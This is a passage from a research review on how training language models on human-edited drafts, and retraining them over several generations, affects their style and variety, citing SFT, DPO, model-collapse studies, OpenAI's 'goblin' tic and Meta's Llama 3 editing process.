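The effect of SFT on summaries depended heavily on the editor, as Theorem 1 would suggest. Training on thorough edits removed over 40% of the later editing, and training on light edits removed almost none, although the three runs behind the 0.93 varied widely. For emails, DPO gave nearly the same result whichever editor supplied the data. But on summaries edited by thorough editors, DPO did worse than no training, which the theorem doesn't explain.

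Adding the two losses together worked far better for summaries than using either alone, but with lightly edited emails it barely improved on the untrained model. The last method in the table trains several models, tries them on incoming requests and increasingly uses whichever model's drafts need the least editing. This method was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures.

The advantage of DPO after light edits may also depend on which model is the test editor. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen in that role, the summary models trained on light edits scored 0.77 with SFT and 0.78 with DPO. The combined loss still had the best score, 0.26.

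This experiment is unusually relevant to style because most of the hidden preferences concerned tone and format. It shows that one round can change a model's style considerably when editors consistently target it. But the edits were far heavier than most human ones. On a summary written before training, the thorough editor's changes amounted to 95% of the draft's length. Simulated editors also work from an explicit list, whereas people overlook many of a model's habits. The scores don't cover habits that weren't on the list, and the researchers didn't compare the model with one trained on text that people wrote from scratch.

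### What happens with human edits

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a multilingual model, Tower-Base, using translators' real corrections to 7,000 English-to-German and 9,290 English-to-Russian translations. Other systems had written the drafts, so the experiment measures how a model picks up another system's wording rather than how it reinforces its own.

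They compared SFT with *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of an ever wider one. They also tried IPO with an added SFT term, and SFT followed by either method. After training, they checked how much more probable the model found the edited translation than the machine's original. The table gives the average difference in log-probability on unseen test translations, leaving out those that editors hadn't changed:

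| Training method | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 0.161 |
| SFT | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| IPO | 0.134 | 0.217 |
| SFT, then IPO | 0.157 | 0.263 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 0.150 | 0.419 |

SFT made both the edited and machine versions more probable, including machine translations the model had never seen. Berger and colleagues suggest that the two versions are so close together in the model's internal representation that making one more probable does the same for the other. In Russian, SFT raised the probability of the machine version more than that of the edited one, so the gap between them narrowed.

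Translators edited the Russian texts much less than the German ones, leaving 57% of the machine translations in the Russian training data unchanged, compared with 6% in the German data. The Russian result is some of the most direct evidence that SFT on lightly edited text can move a model towards the unedited draft. However, part of the increase reflects learning the task, because before training, Tower-Base often translated the instruction instead of the source text when asked for Russian.

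IPO alone lowered the probability of both the machine's version and the edited version, but lowered the machine's more. The model couldn't learn the missing skill this way, and its Russian translations scored 72.9 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure, against 93.6 after SFT. Using SFT first and then IPO with an SFT term gave the best scores, 94.8 for Russian and 97.6 for German. These scores measure translation quality, so the evidence about wording comes from the probabilities.

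*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* studied clinical notes that a model had drafted and doctors and scribes had edited, changing 6.17% of the tokens on average. In a separate set of consultations, notes that people wrote independently differed from the model's drafts in 45.59% of tokens. The comparison is rough because the two sets of consultations differ, but it suggests that edited notes are much closer to the model's draft than independently written notes are.

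The paper's method, SALT, mentioned earlier, counts unchanged words as approved. It aligns the draft with the edited note, then applies the loss −log(1 − *p*) to each deleted word and the ordinary SFT loss, −log *p*, to every other word, where *p* is the word's probability. Retained words appear in both texts and are counted twice in the loss, so SALT can train the model to repeat unchanged wording even more directly than SFT does.

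The researchers trained a T5 summarisation model on 1,279 edited summaries from seven physicians' notes. SALT scored 58.39 out of 100 for word overlap with new edited summaries, compared with 57.77 for SFT. Its output contained about 5% fewer of the words that users had deleted from the original drafts and 3% more of those they had kept. It contained 7% fewer of the words they had added, but more of the medical concepts they had added. The method improved the notes overall but did not consistently adopt the editors' wording.

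Mixing in human-written notes helped more than SALT did on its own. Adding one such note for every two edited summaries raised the score for plain SFT to 59.57, and SALT with a similar treatment of the older notes reached 60.43. Training on edited summaries alone had lowered overlap with the older human-written notes from 36.07 to 34.27, and adding human-written notes to plain SFT brought it back up to 35.55. The two datasets used different kinds of transcripts, so style doesn't fully explain the drop.

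The researchers compared SALT with DPO only on GPT-2 (117 million parameters). Word overlap was 0.394 for SALT, 0.381 for SFT, and 0.379 or 0.372 for DPO, depending on β. They argue that DPO penalises the entire draft even though most of its words also appear in the edited note. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which applies SALT to factual corrections in clinical summaries, makes the same objection. This overstates the problem, because words before the first edit receive no net penalty, and the reward for the edited note partly offsets the penalty on later shared words.

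### When the two texts are too similar

More seriously, DPO can make the edited text less probable. The loss falls whenever the edited text becomes more probable relative to the draft, so both probabilities can drop as long as the draft's drops faster. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on held-out data.

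In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. Training a smaller model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and DPO moves the model's output along the difference between the two words' lists. Subtracting one list from the other largely cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, such as their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may favour an unintended word.

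An edited draft and its original have a great deal in common, so this looks like bad news for training on light edits. Pal and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, had indeed suggested that pairs separated by few edits cause the problem. Razin and colleagues tested this on ordinary preference data and found that the number of edits between two responses did not predict displacement. Similarity in the model's internal representations did. They call their measure the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

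CHES = *S*₊ · *S*₋ − *S*₊ · *S*₊,

where *S*₊ and *S*₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. In the datasets they tested, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred response's probability, while pairs with low scores made it more probable.

The formula tends to give higher scores to edits that shorten a draft. Over 99% of the products between responses' vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. As a crude example, if every word had the same vector of length 1, shortening the Suez answer from 57 words to 41 would score 41 × 57 − 41 × 41 = 656, while lengthening it from 41 to 57 would score −912. Deleting filler is one of the main ways an editor might reduce a model's style, but DPO may handle the resulting pairs worst.

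Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but both responses in a pair were often refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but improved refusals less.

Both fixes have drawbacks when the data consists of edits. Filtering out similar pairs would probably discard many light edits and keep the heavy rewrites. Adding an SFT term once again trains the model to produce every word the editor left unchanged. Still, the combined loss did well on the simulated summaries, and the translation model did best when SFT came first, so some direct training on the edited text seems worthwhile.

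Researchers disagree about how much similarity is desirable. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of responses with similar meanings. It suggests that displacement can occur when updates from many pairs interfere with each other, but Razin and colleagues found it even with a single prompt.

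*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) creates pairs of similar answers by having a stronger model make minimal improvements to a weaker model's answer, to isolate what made it better. The human revisions used for Llama 3 seem to have aimed for larger differences in quality. But the paper's "minimal" revisions are still substantial, scoring only 43 out of 100 for overlap with the original answers, so they are a poor guide to edits that change 6% of a note.

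### Training only on the edited words

Developers could avoid rewarding style that the editor left untouched by excluding the unchanged words from the loss. Those words would remain in the context, but the model would train only where the editor made changes. With greedily generated drafts, this would remove the reinforcement that SFT gives to phrases the model already tends to use.

There is little evidence on how well this works. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* partly tests it by giving changed words more or less weight in SFT without excluding the rest. The overlap score hardly moved, at 57.84 with more weight and 57.70 with less, against 57.77 for equal weights. With extra weight, the model used about 4% more of the words that editors had added, but its use of the words they had deleted barely fell. Berger and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs that, much like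 SALT, gave deleted words a negative weight.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains a model towards the editor's replacement from the point where the model's answer went wrong. It also sets out a DPO version that compares only the replacement with the words it replaced, so the text that both answers share after the edit can't affect the result. The paper leaves a systematic comparison of the two methods to future work.

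Ignoring untouched words also discards the evidence that an editor accepted them. Suppose a developer trains only where editors deleted or inserted the sign-off, including the end marker that takes its place after a deletion. With the selective editors, the model learns to add the line from 0.8% of drafts and to end without it from 10.8%, so the target frequency is about 7%, compared with 50% under ordinary SFT. With the light editors, the target frequency is 31%, compared with 59% under ordinary SFT.

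A developer could compromise by giving untouched text a tenth of the normal weight, which would put the selective editors' target at 28%. A low weight makes more sense the more often people keep a phrase only because they didn't notice it.

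## What happens over several generations of retraining

The training results so far come from a single round, so they can't show whether a habit that survives editing grows in the next drafts. Several research groups have repeated the cycle of generating text and training on it for five to twenty rounds, but none had people edit the text between rounds. Some added fresh human writing or an automatic filter. These experiments provide a baseline for what happens without human editing, but they don't test its effect.

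### The early result

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six successive generations of a small model, OPT-350M, on each of three tasks: summarising news, completing the abstracts of scientific papers and writing stories. They trained the first generation on human-written examples. Each later generation started from a new copy of OPT-350M and learned only from its predecessor's output, with the same number of examples. Humans wrote all the prompts, but nobody corrected the models' answers.

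The researchers measured variety in three ways. For vocabulary, they counted distinct words and phrases and checked how much the outputs overlapped. For meaning, they used a program that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and took the average distance between sentences. For syntax, they represented each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations and compared the trees' shapes. Variety fell consistently over the rounds, especially in the tasks that left the most room for creativity. *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that syntactic variety fell fastest in these experiments.

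A news summary of about 28 tokens follows an article of about 386, so the prompt fixes most of the content and leaves the model some choice over phrasing. The same is true when a user asks for a date or supplies the facts for an email. If form narrows before content does, an editor who checks a draft's facts could miss most of the change.

In one abstract, the prompt was about a system for translating between Chinese and Japanese, and the human author went on to describe the techniques it used. The third model's version invented extra language pairs and described the system as using "a simple but effective method", a stock phrase in abstracts. This is only one example, and a model this small would have written poor abstracts anyway.

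### Which structures disappear first

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a longer loop with larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on them. They repeated every condition five times. They drew their predictions from the research on human language that Griffiths and Kalish helped to found.

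Their main measure is *compositionality*, or how closely the form of a sentence follows its meaning. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" have the same roles (a giver, a gift and a receiver) and the same grammatical pattern. The score is high if pairs of sentences with similar roles also tend to have similar patterns. The researchers also tracked how many verbs took regular forms. These are the results for LLaMA-2, with the verbs in English:

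| | Human text | Starting data | Generation 3, no filter | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Regular verb forms | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose to a peak of 0.47 and then fell well below its starting value. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that learners favour regular patterns, which makes the language more systematic at first, but that this preference then removes useful distinctions if the text doesn't have to communicate anything. To check that the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise, they started another chain from artificially regular text. Compositionality again rose and then fell, from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.33, although the rise was small.

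The quality filter is the closest this experiment comes to editing. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements agreed with one another and whether a summary would preserve its meaning. Only the top-scoring 70% were used for training. Keeping a random 70% instead left compositionality at 0.33 in the last generation, about the same as with no filter, so the benefit came from the filter's criteria rather than from discarding text.

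The results for verbs are less reassuring, because even with the quality filter, the models ended up using regular forms noticeably more often than people do. Irregular forms declined by 15% with the filter and 43% without it. The filter checked whether a passage conveyed its content, and "wringed" conveys as much as "wrung". Editors who only correct facts may similarly keep the content sound and slow the drift in style without stopping it. This is an analogy, since the filter was a model and could only accept or reject whole passages.

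The losses were also uneven. By generation 10 without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, and basic syntactic patterns lasted 8.7. Rhetorical questions help give writing a voice, but their absence from any one answer doesn't look like an error an editor should fix.

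### Restarting or continuing

Guo, Wu and Yiu started every generation from the same base model instead of training the previous generation's model further. Only text passed from one generation to the next, so any decline had to come through the text. If they had continued from the previous model, each generation would also have inherited parameters changed by the earlier rounds of training. Restarting also matches the theory, in which every learner begins with the same prior.

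For a developer, the choice affects where the loop ends. Suppose the selective editors from the sign-off example correct the drafts of a model that starts with the line in 60% of its answers, and each round moves the model only halfway from its starting point to the frequency in the edited text. These invented numbers give:

| | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
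| Continue from the latest model | 55% | 50.5% | 27% | 10% |
| Restart from the original model | 55% | 53% | 52% | 52% |

Each restart brings back half of the original habit, so the editors never reduce it much. If the developer instead restarted from a plain pre-trained model that used the line in 5% of answers, the frequency would settle at about 6%, which is lower than editing alone would achieve. Restarting therefore protects against a model's acquired habits only if the starting model doesn't have them.

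The models in these two experiments, OPT and LLaMA-2, were pre-trained mostly on human writing. Variety declined even though every restart went back to those pre-trained models.

### Separating synthetic data from extra training

If a model gets worse after five rounds of retraining, the cause may be the synthetic text or the extra training. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, separated the two with a matched control. They started two lineages from the same model. One trained on its own output in every round, while the other trained on fresh real text with the same number of tokens and the same settings. In each round, both lineages continued from their latest model, and neither involved editing.

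After five rounds, the synthetic lineage's perplexity on unseen real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Pythia's perplexity rose from 23.2 to roughly 30 even in the control, which was retrained on real text, so comparing the synthetic lineage with the original model would have given a ratio of about 2.75 and overstated the harm from synthetic data. Gemma's control improved over the rounds, so the same comparison would have understated the harm.

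The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with *sparse autoencoders*, which describe it as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. In Gemma, a catalogue made for the original model still described an early layer well after five rounds, but its fit to a late layer got progressively worse. Updating the catalogue restored most of the fit. A developer who monitors a habit through a model's internals might therefore have to refit the tool as retraining continues.

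Five rounds are expensive, so each lineage had only one training run, and some of the gap between the two models may be luck. But the gap grew steadily from round to round, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Adding fresh human writing

The experiment in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) is closer to how a developer might collect data. In each of 20 generations, a model wrote social media posts or encyclopedia paragraphs, which went into a growing pool along with newly sampled human ones. The next model trained on 4,000 texts from the pool, starting afresh each time from one of four base models with between one and two billion parameters.

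With one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. The losses grew at an eighth and again at a quarter, then levelled off. Batches with half or more synthetic text all did about equally badly. A developer who collects only edited drafts has no text that someone wrote without seeing a model's answer. If the edits barely change the style, that developer is in the range where the losses have levelled off, and replacing a tenth of the edited drafts with independent human writing might achieve very little. However, the thresholds varied with the material. Two collections suffered much less than the tweets did, and Wikipedia text lost most at intermediate proportions, for reasons the researchers could only guess at.

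To find out why the collections differed, they divided four of them into 800 clusters of related texts and ran two chains on each. Losses tended to be larger when the human text had a more varied vocabulary, and smaller when it covered a wider range of subjects or a model judged it to be of higher quality. These are correlations between clusters, so changing one property of a dataset wouldn't necessarily change the outcome. But they make it doubtful that editors can protect a model simply by replacing the words it overuses with a wider range of synonyms.

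The effects also stayed mostly within one kind of text. When the researchers mixed tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs in the same chain, they found 21 significant effects of the human data on the outcome, and only three were between different kinds of text. Collecting thousands of edited emails may therefore have little effect on the style of a company's model when it answers history questions. This fits the earlier example in which editors deleted a sign-off only from medical answers and the model kept it everywhere else.

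In an experiment relevant to framing, they trained chains on tweets by United States senators and had a model rate each tweet's political lean. Over the generations, neutral tweets gradually replaced those from both extremes. But when the human tweets leaned moderately left, the final ones leaned further left, and when the human tweets leaned moderately right, the lean reversed. So the drift wasn't simply an exaggeration of the lean in the data. The base models may have their own political lean, which returns each time training restarts from them.

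Kovač and colleagues list the lack of human intervention as a limitation of their work. They point out that people might refuse to use a model's poor text and might change how they write in response to what they read.

### How small sampling choices compound

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much the sampling settings matter over many rounds. They trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, to continue Wikipedia passages, and then retrained fresh copies on their predecessors' continuations for nine generations. Nobody edited the continuations. The table gives their score for varied wording, which is 88.8 for the human text, before and after the nine generations:

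| How the model picks each token | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at the usual temperature of 1 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | 84.6 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Always taking the likeliest token | 1.0 → 0.7 | 7.0 → 3.0 |

At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2's score in the first generation is almost the same as the human score. After nine generations, both models have lost about 70% of their variety.

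In the earlier closing-line example, one round at a temperature of 0.9 raises the line's frequency from 40% to only 40.8%, an amplification factor of 1.02. If each model learns its training text perfectly and is sampled at the same temperature, the frequency reaches 51% after nine rounds. The same compounding happens at every other choice of wording in the text.

Editors could cancel an amplification factor of 1.02 by deleting the line from only about 2% of the drafts that contain it. People in the editing studies changed em dashes and stock phrases far more often than that. Light editing could therefore counter this kind of drift in any habit that editors notice. For habits they never edit, the developer can avoid the amplification by sampling at a temperature of 1.

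With that setting, SmolLM2 stayed close to human text, but GPT-2 drifted into incoherence. GPT-2's wording became more varied than people's, while its score for overall resemblance to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. Human editors would probably catch that failure at once, since an incoherent paragraph is much easier to notice than a slightly repetitive one.

### Whether answers get longer

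Drafts may well get longer with each generation, because editors tend to leave length alone. The best-known example comes from preference training without human editors. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper from Meta and New York University, describes a Llama 2 model that wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself and then trained with DPO on its best and worst. Over two rounds, its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then to 2,552.

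Editors would have had to cut the average answer by about 30% in the first round and 39% in the second to cancel that growth. The *HelpSteer3* editors lengthened the answers they edited by 2%. If a developer selected drafts this way before giving them to such editors, the answers would keep getting longer.

The growth can be avoided, though. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a follow-up from the same year, added a rule that treats the shortest of several nearly equal answers as the best one. With this rule, average length stayed close to 2,000 characters over four rounds, and the model kept improving on a benchmark that corrects for length. Light editing probably wouldn't have controlled length as well.

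The other multi-round experiments provide little evidence about length, since most of them fixed it in advance. Drayson and colleagues' models, for example, always wrote 256 tokens. The closest measure they report is a readability score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. It fell from 41 to −10 for GPT-2 at the usual temperature and rose from 53 to 65 for SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9. Models in a loop can evidently become wordier or plainer, depending on the model and the sampling.

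### Filtering the text between rounds

Nobody has tried human editing over several rounds of retraining, so automatic filters are the best-tested intervention. Drayson and colleagues built theirs for a developer who can't tell which texts in a pool were written by people. They trained a detector to estimate the probability *q* that a model wrote a given text, then drew training examples with weights proportional to (1 − *q*)^*b*. A larger *b* favours human-looking text more strongly. With *b* at 1, a text with an estimated 20% chance of being synthetic gets four times the weight of one at 80%.

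In distinguishing human from model text, the detector scored 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on new subjects and an unfamiliar model. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the detector on mixed pools of human and synthetic text lowered the final models' perplexity by 1.5% to 25.7%. When the pools had equal amounts of each, the models did better than models trained on the human text alone.

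Every text in those pools was either human or synthetic. In a pool of edited drafts, the detector would give more weight to drafts that people had changed heavily, but also to drafts with superficial changes like those that made the restaurant apology in the study by Baumler and colleagues look human to a detector. Over several rounds, such a filter might favour text that looks human on the surface but keeps a model's structure.

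Mitchell's filter needs no detector, or any other model. For each position in a document, it finds the length Λ of the shortest run of words, starting there, that hasn't appeared earlier. A repetitive document has long runs. The score for a document of *n* words is

*n* log₂ *n* / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ),

which estimates the text's *entropy rate*, or how much new information each word carries on average.

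Mitchell trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six generations, continuing from the latest model each time. In each generation, the model wrote 80 long documents, and 40 of them became the next training set. By the end, choosing the documents with the highest entropy rate gave 42% more distinct three-word phrases, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than choosing at random. A filter based on the model's own uncertainty made no significant difference to any of these measures. After one round of training, the model was almost equally uncertain about all its documents, so its uncertainty was no longer a useful basis for choosing among them.

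The entropy filter slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the last generation, the score was 0.79 bits per word without the filter and 1.43 with it. For a 1,500-word document, those scores correspond to average runs of about 13 and 7 words before anything new appears. The documents that the filter chose at the start scored 3.98, which corresponds to runs of fewer than three words. Accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning dropped from 73% to about 65% both with and without the filter. Training on only 40 documents per round is an unusually harsh test, so the percentages may not carry over to larger datasets.

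A more basic limitation for an assistant's style is that the filter looks for repetition within a document. An answer that opens with "Great question!" can score well even if every other answer opens the same way, because the phrase appears only once in each. To find such habits, a filter would have to compare answers with one another.

Some filters make diversity decline faster. Mitchell notes that this happened when Guo and colleagues kept only the sentences that a grammar classifier rated most acceptable. Unusual sentences are more likely to look wrong. Human editors told to fix anything that sounds odd could have the same effect, since they would remove rare phrasing that is already disappearing through retraining.

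### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have retrained a language model over several rounds on drafts that people edited. The experiments described here differ in most other respects, but they all lack this step:

| | Models trained in sequence | Each round starts from | Human-written answers after the first round | Closest thing to editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 6 | The base model | None | None in the main runs |
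| Guo, Wu and Yiu | 10 | The base model | None | A larger model rejects 30% of passages |
| Gupte and colleagues | 5 | The latest model | Only in the control | None |
| Kovač and colleagues | 20 | One of four base models | New ones every round | None |
| Drayson and colleagues | 10 | The base model | In the mixed pools | A detector favours human-looking text |
| Mitchell | 6 | The latest model | None | A filter rejects repetitive documents |

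An experiment to fill this gap would need three lineages that start from the same model and use the same prompts. The first would train on its own drafts after people had edited them, the second on its own unedited drafts, and the third on answers that people wrote without seeing a draft. Each lineage would get the same amount of text and training in every round. In the first two, the newly trained model would write the drafts for the next round, so that any change in the model could affect its later training data.

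Comparing the edited lineage with the unedited one would show how much drift the editing prevents, and comparing it with the human-written one would show how much model style persists despite the editing. The human-written lineage would also show any change caused by repeated training alone, as Gupte and colleagues' control did.

Some evidence suggests that one round of training on human-written text brings the variety of a model's answers closer to the human level. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people on how often two answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are. On three large surveys, answers from three of the four models initially coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four models came close to the human level. On programming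 problems, some models' answers were initially more varied than people's and others' were less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the rate at which answers coincide can differ between a model and its target by at most the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model is from its target. In the edited lineage, the target would be the edited drafts, so a well-trained model should be about as varied as they are. It is an open question how varied the drafts remain when each batch descends from the last.

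The researchers should choose which features to track before they start, by comparing the model's first drafts with the unaided answers. They should include some that editors often catch, such as em dashes, and some that editors seem to leave alone, such as the order of points and the way an answer opens. They would record how often each feature appears in the drafts, in the edited texts and in the next model's drafts. Comparing the drafts with the edited texts gives the removal and insertion rates. Comparing the edited texts with the next model's drafts shows whether training and sampling have amplified the feature, which would distinguish reinforcement from persistence.

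Detecting small changes requires large samples. With the light editors in the earlier model, a feature falls from 60% to 59% in one round. With 1,000 drafts per round, the typical random error in such a comparison is about 2.2 percentage points, so the change would be too small to detect. After five rounds the feature would be at 55.5%, a drop just large enough to detect. Drafts cost almost nothing to generate, so the researchers could measure 20,000 of them while having people edit only 1,000. They would still need to repeat each lineage a few times, because training varies from run to run.

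Editing would take the most work. Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers needed seven minutes per paragraph. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would take about 117 hours, and five rounds would take about 580 hours for one lineage. The unedited lineage needs no human work, and people could write all the unaided answers in advance because those answers don't depend on the model.

The design could also test whether editors get used to the model's style. The researchers would set aside some first-round drafts and mix a few unseen ones into every later batch. If the same editors remove fewer of the model's habits from first-round drafts in the fifth round than they did in the first, the editors have changed, regardless of any change in the model.

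## What is known from deployed systems

Companies already retrain commercial models on text that earlier models helped to write, but without the control groups an experiment would need. They occasionally publish accounts of what happened. In 2026 OpenAI traced a verbal habit through several versions of GPT-5, and Meta has described how people edited responses for Llama 3. Wikipedia's smaller language editions provide a different kind of record, because volunteers there publish machine translations with anywhere from no revision to hours of it.

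### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the count. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. This did not seem alarming at the time, but a few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

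ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, created by a standing instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about science. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The instruction to be playful explains part of that difference, but it doesn't explain the remaining third of the mentions, which came from responses without the instruction.

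OpenAI then audited the rewards it had used in reinforcement learning by comparing outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This figure measures how often the reward favoured those outputs, not by how much, so it can't be converted into an amplification factor.

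In the most informative test, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy instruction. It gave the reward only when the instruction was present, yet the words became more common in both conditions, by nearly the same proportion. One possible reason is the way a model turns raw scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by roughly the same factor, whatever its starting probability. If training added 0.7 to the score of "goblin" in every context, the word would become about twice as common, whether it had appeared in one answer in 50 or one in 5,000. OpenAI doesn't propose this mechanism, but its result is consistent with it.

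The habit of mentioning goblins spread from one personality setting to the others, so a habit can't be assumed to stay where it was learned. In experiments by Kovač and colleagues, by contrast, the effects of training on tweets or encyclopedia paragraphs mostly stayed within that kind of text. Perhaps the goblin habit spread because switching personality changes a response much less than switching genre does.

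OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain the word "goblin". The model then writes "goblin" more often, developers reuse its outputs for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the next round of training makes the word more likely still. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

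GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence for this loop, because it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the faulty reward was part of that training. If it was, the increase could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both. OpenAI reports no comparison in which it cleaned the SFT data and kept the reward, or did the reverse. It therefore has strong evidence that the habit spread between settings, but only circumstantial evidence that SFT strengthened it.

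How often a word appears in a released product's answers also depends on how people use the product. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers in mid-March, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. That drop came from removing a setting and may not reflect any change in how the model itself writes.

OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other animals unless they are clearly relevant to the request. Such an instruction can keep the words out of the output without changing the model's underlying habit. The filter is closer to the work of an editor who checks only for words on a list, so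 a filter for the two original words would have missed examples that mentioned raccoons.

OpenAI describes no human editing in this history. A reward started the loop, so the case suggests that reusing a model's outputs can spread a style, but not that training on edited drafts does. It does show why editors might miss such a habit. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so an editor would have little reason to delete one. If the word's frequency rose from 1 to 2.75 per 1,000 answers, an editor reading 400 drafts would expect to see it 0.4 times before the increase and 1.1 times after, too few to notice a trend.

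Light editing might also have been too weak to prevent the increase. If the whole 175% increase had happened in one round, editors would have had to remove the word from 64% of the drafts that contained it to keep its frequency from rising. The professional writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study edited the models' most frequently corrected stock phrase only 54% of the time, even though they were looking for clichés. However, the increase occurred over the whole development of a new model, which may have included several rounds with a smaller rise in each.

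### What Meta did with edited responses

Unlike OpenAI's account, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes human edits as a regular part of the process. After each of its six rounds, Meta gave annotators several models. For each prompt, annotators saw responses from two different models and marked how strongly they preferred one on a four-point scale. Meta then encouraged them to improve the response they had chosen. This produced sets of three responses in a fixed order, with the edited one first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one.

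Annotators could edit a response by changing the text themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own response, so some edited responses may contain no words written by a person. Meta says that "a portion" of the preference data includes an edited response, but it doesn't give the size of that portion, the share that people edited by hand or the amount of text they changed.

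The edits also reach the model indirectly. Meta uses the ranked responses to train a *reward model*, a separate program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The latest language model then writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best. These answers, along with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data, become the targets for SFT. At this step, an edit can affect which of the model's own answers is picked, but not how the answers are worded. Meta also trains with DPO on the most recent preference data, but does not specify how it uses the edited responses there.

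Choosing one answer from many candidates can have a large effect on style. As an extreme example, suppose that 1% of the model's answers have some feature and the reward model always scores answers with it highest. The feature would then appear in about 10% of the winning answers with 10 candidates, and in 26% with 30. Real preferences are weaker, and they may disfavor a feature instead. Still, Meta's selection step can change a rare habit more in one round than light editing of a fraction of the responses can.

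Theoretical work on model collapse treats accumulating data and replacing it as alternatives, but Meta did both. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far and used only the latest batches for DPO. SFT started from a pre-trained model, but the best model from the previous round usually generated the new candidate responses, so that model's style could still carry over.

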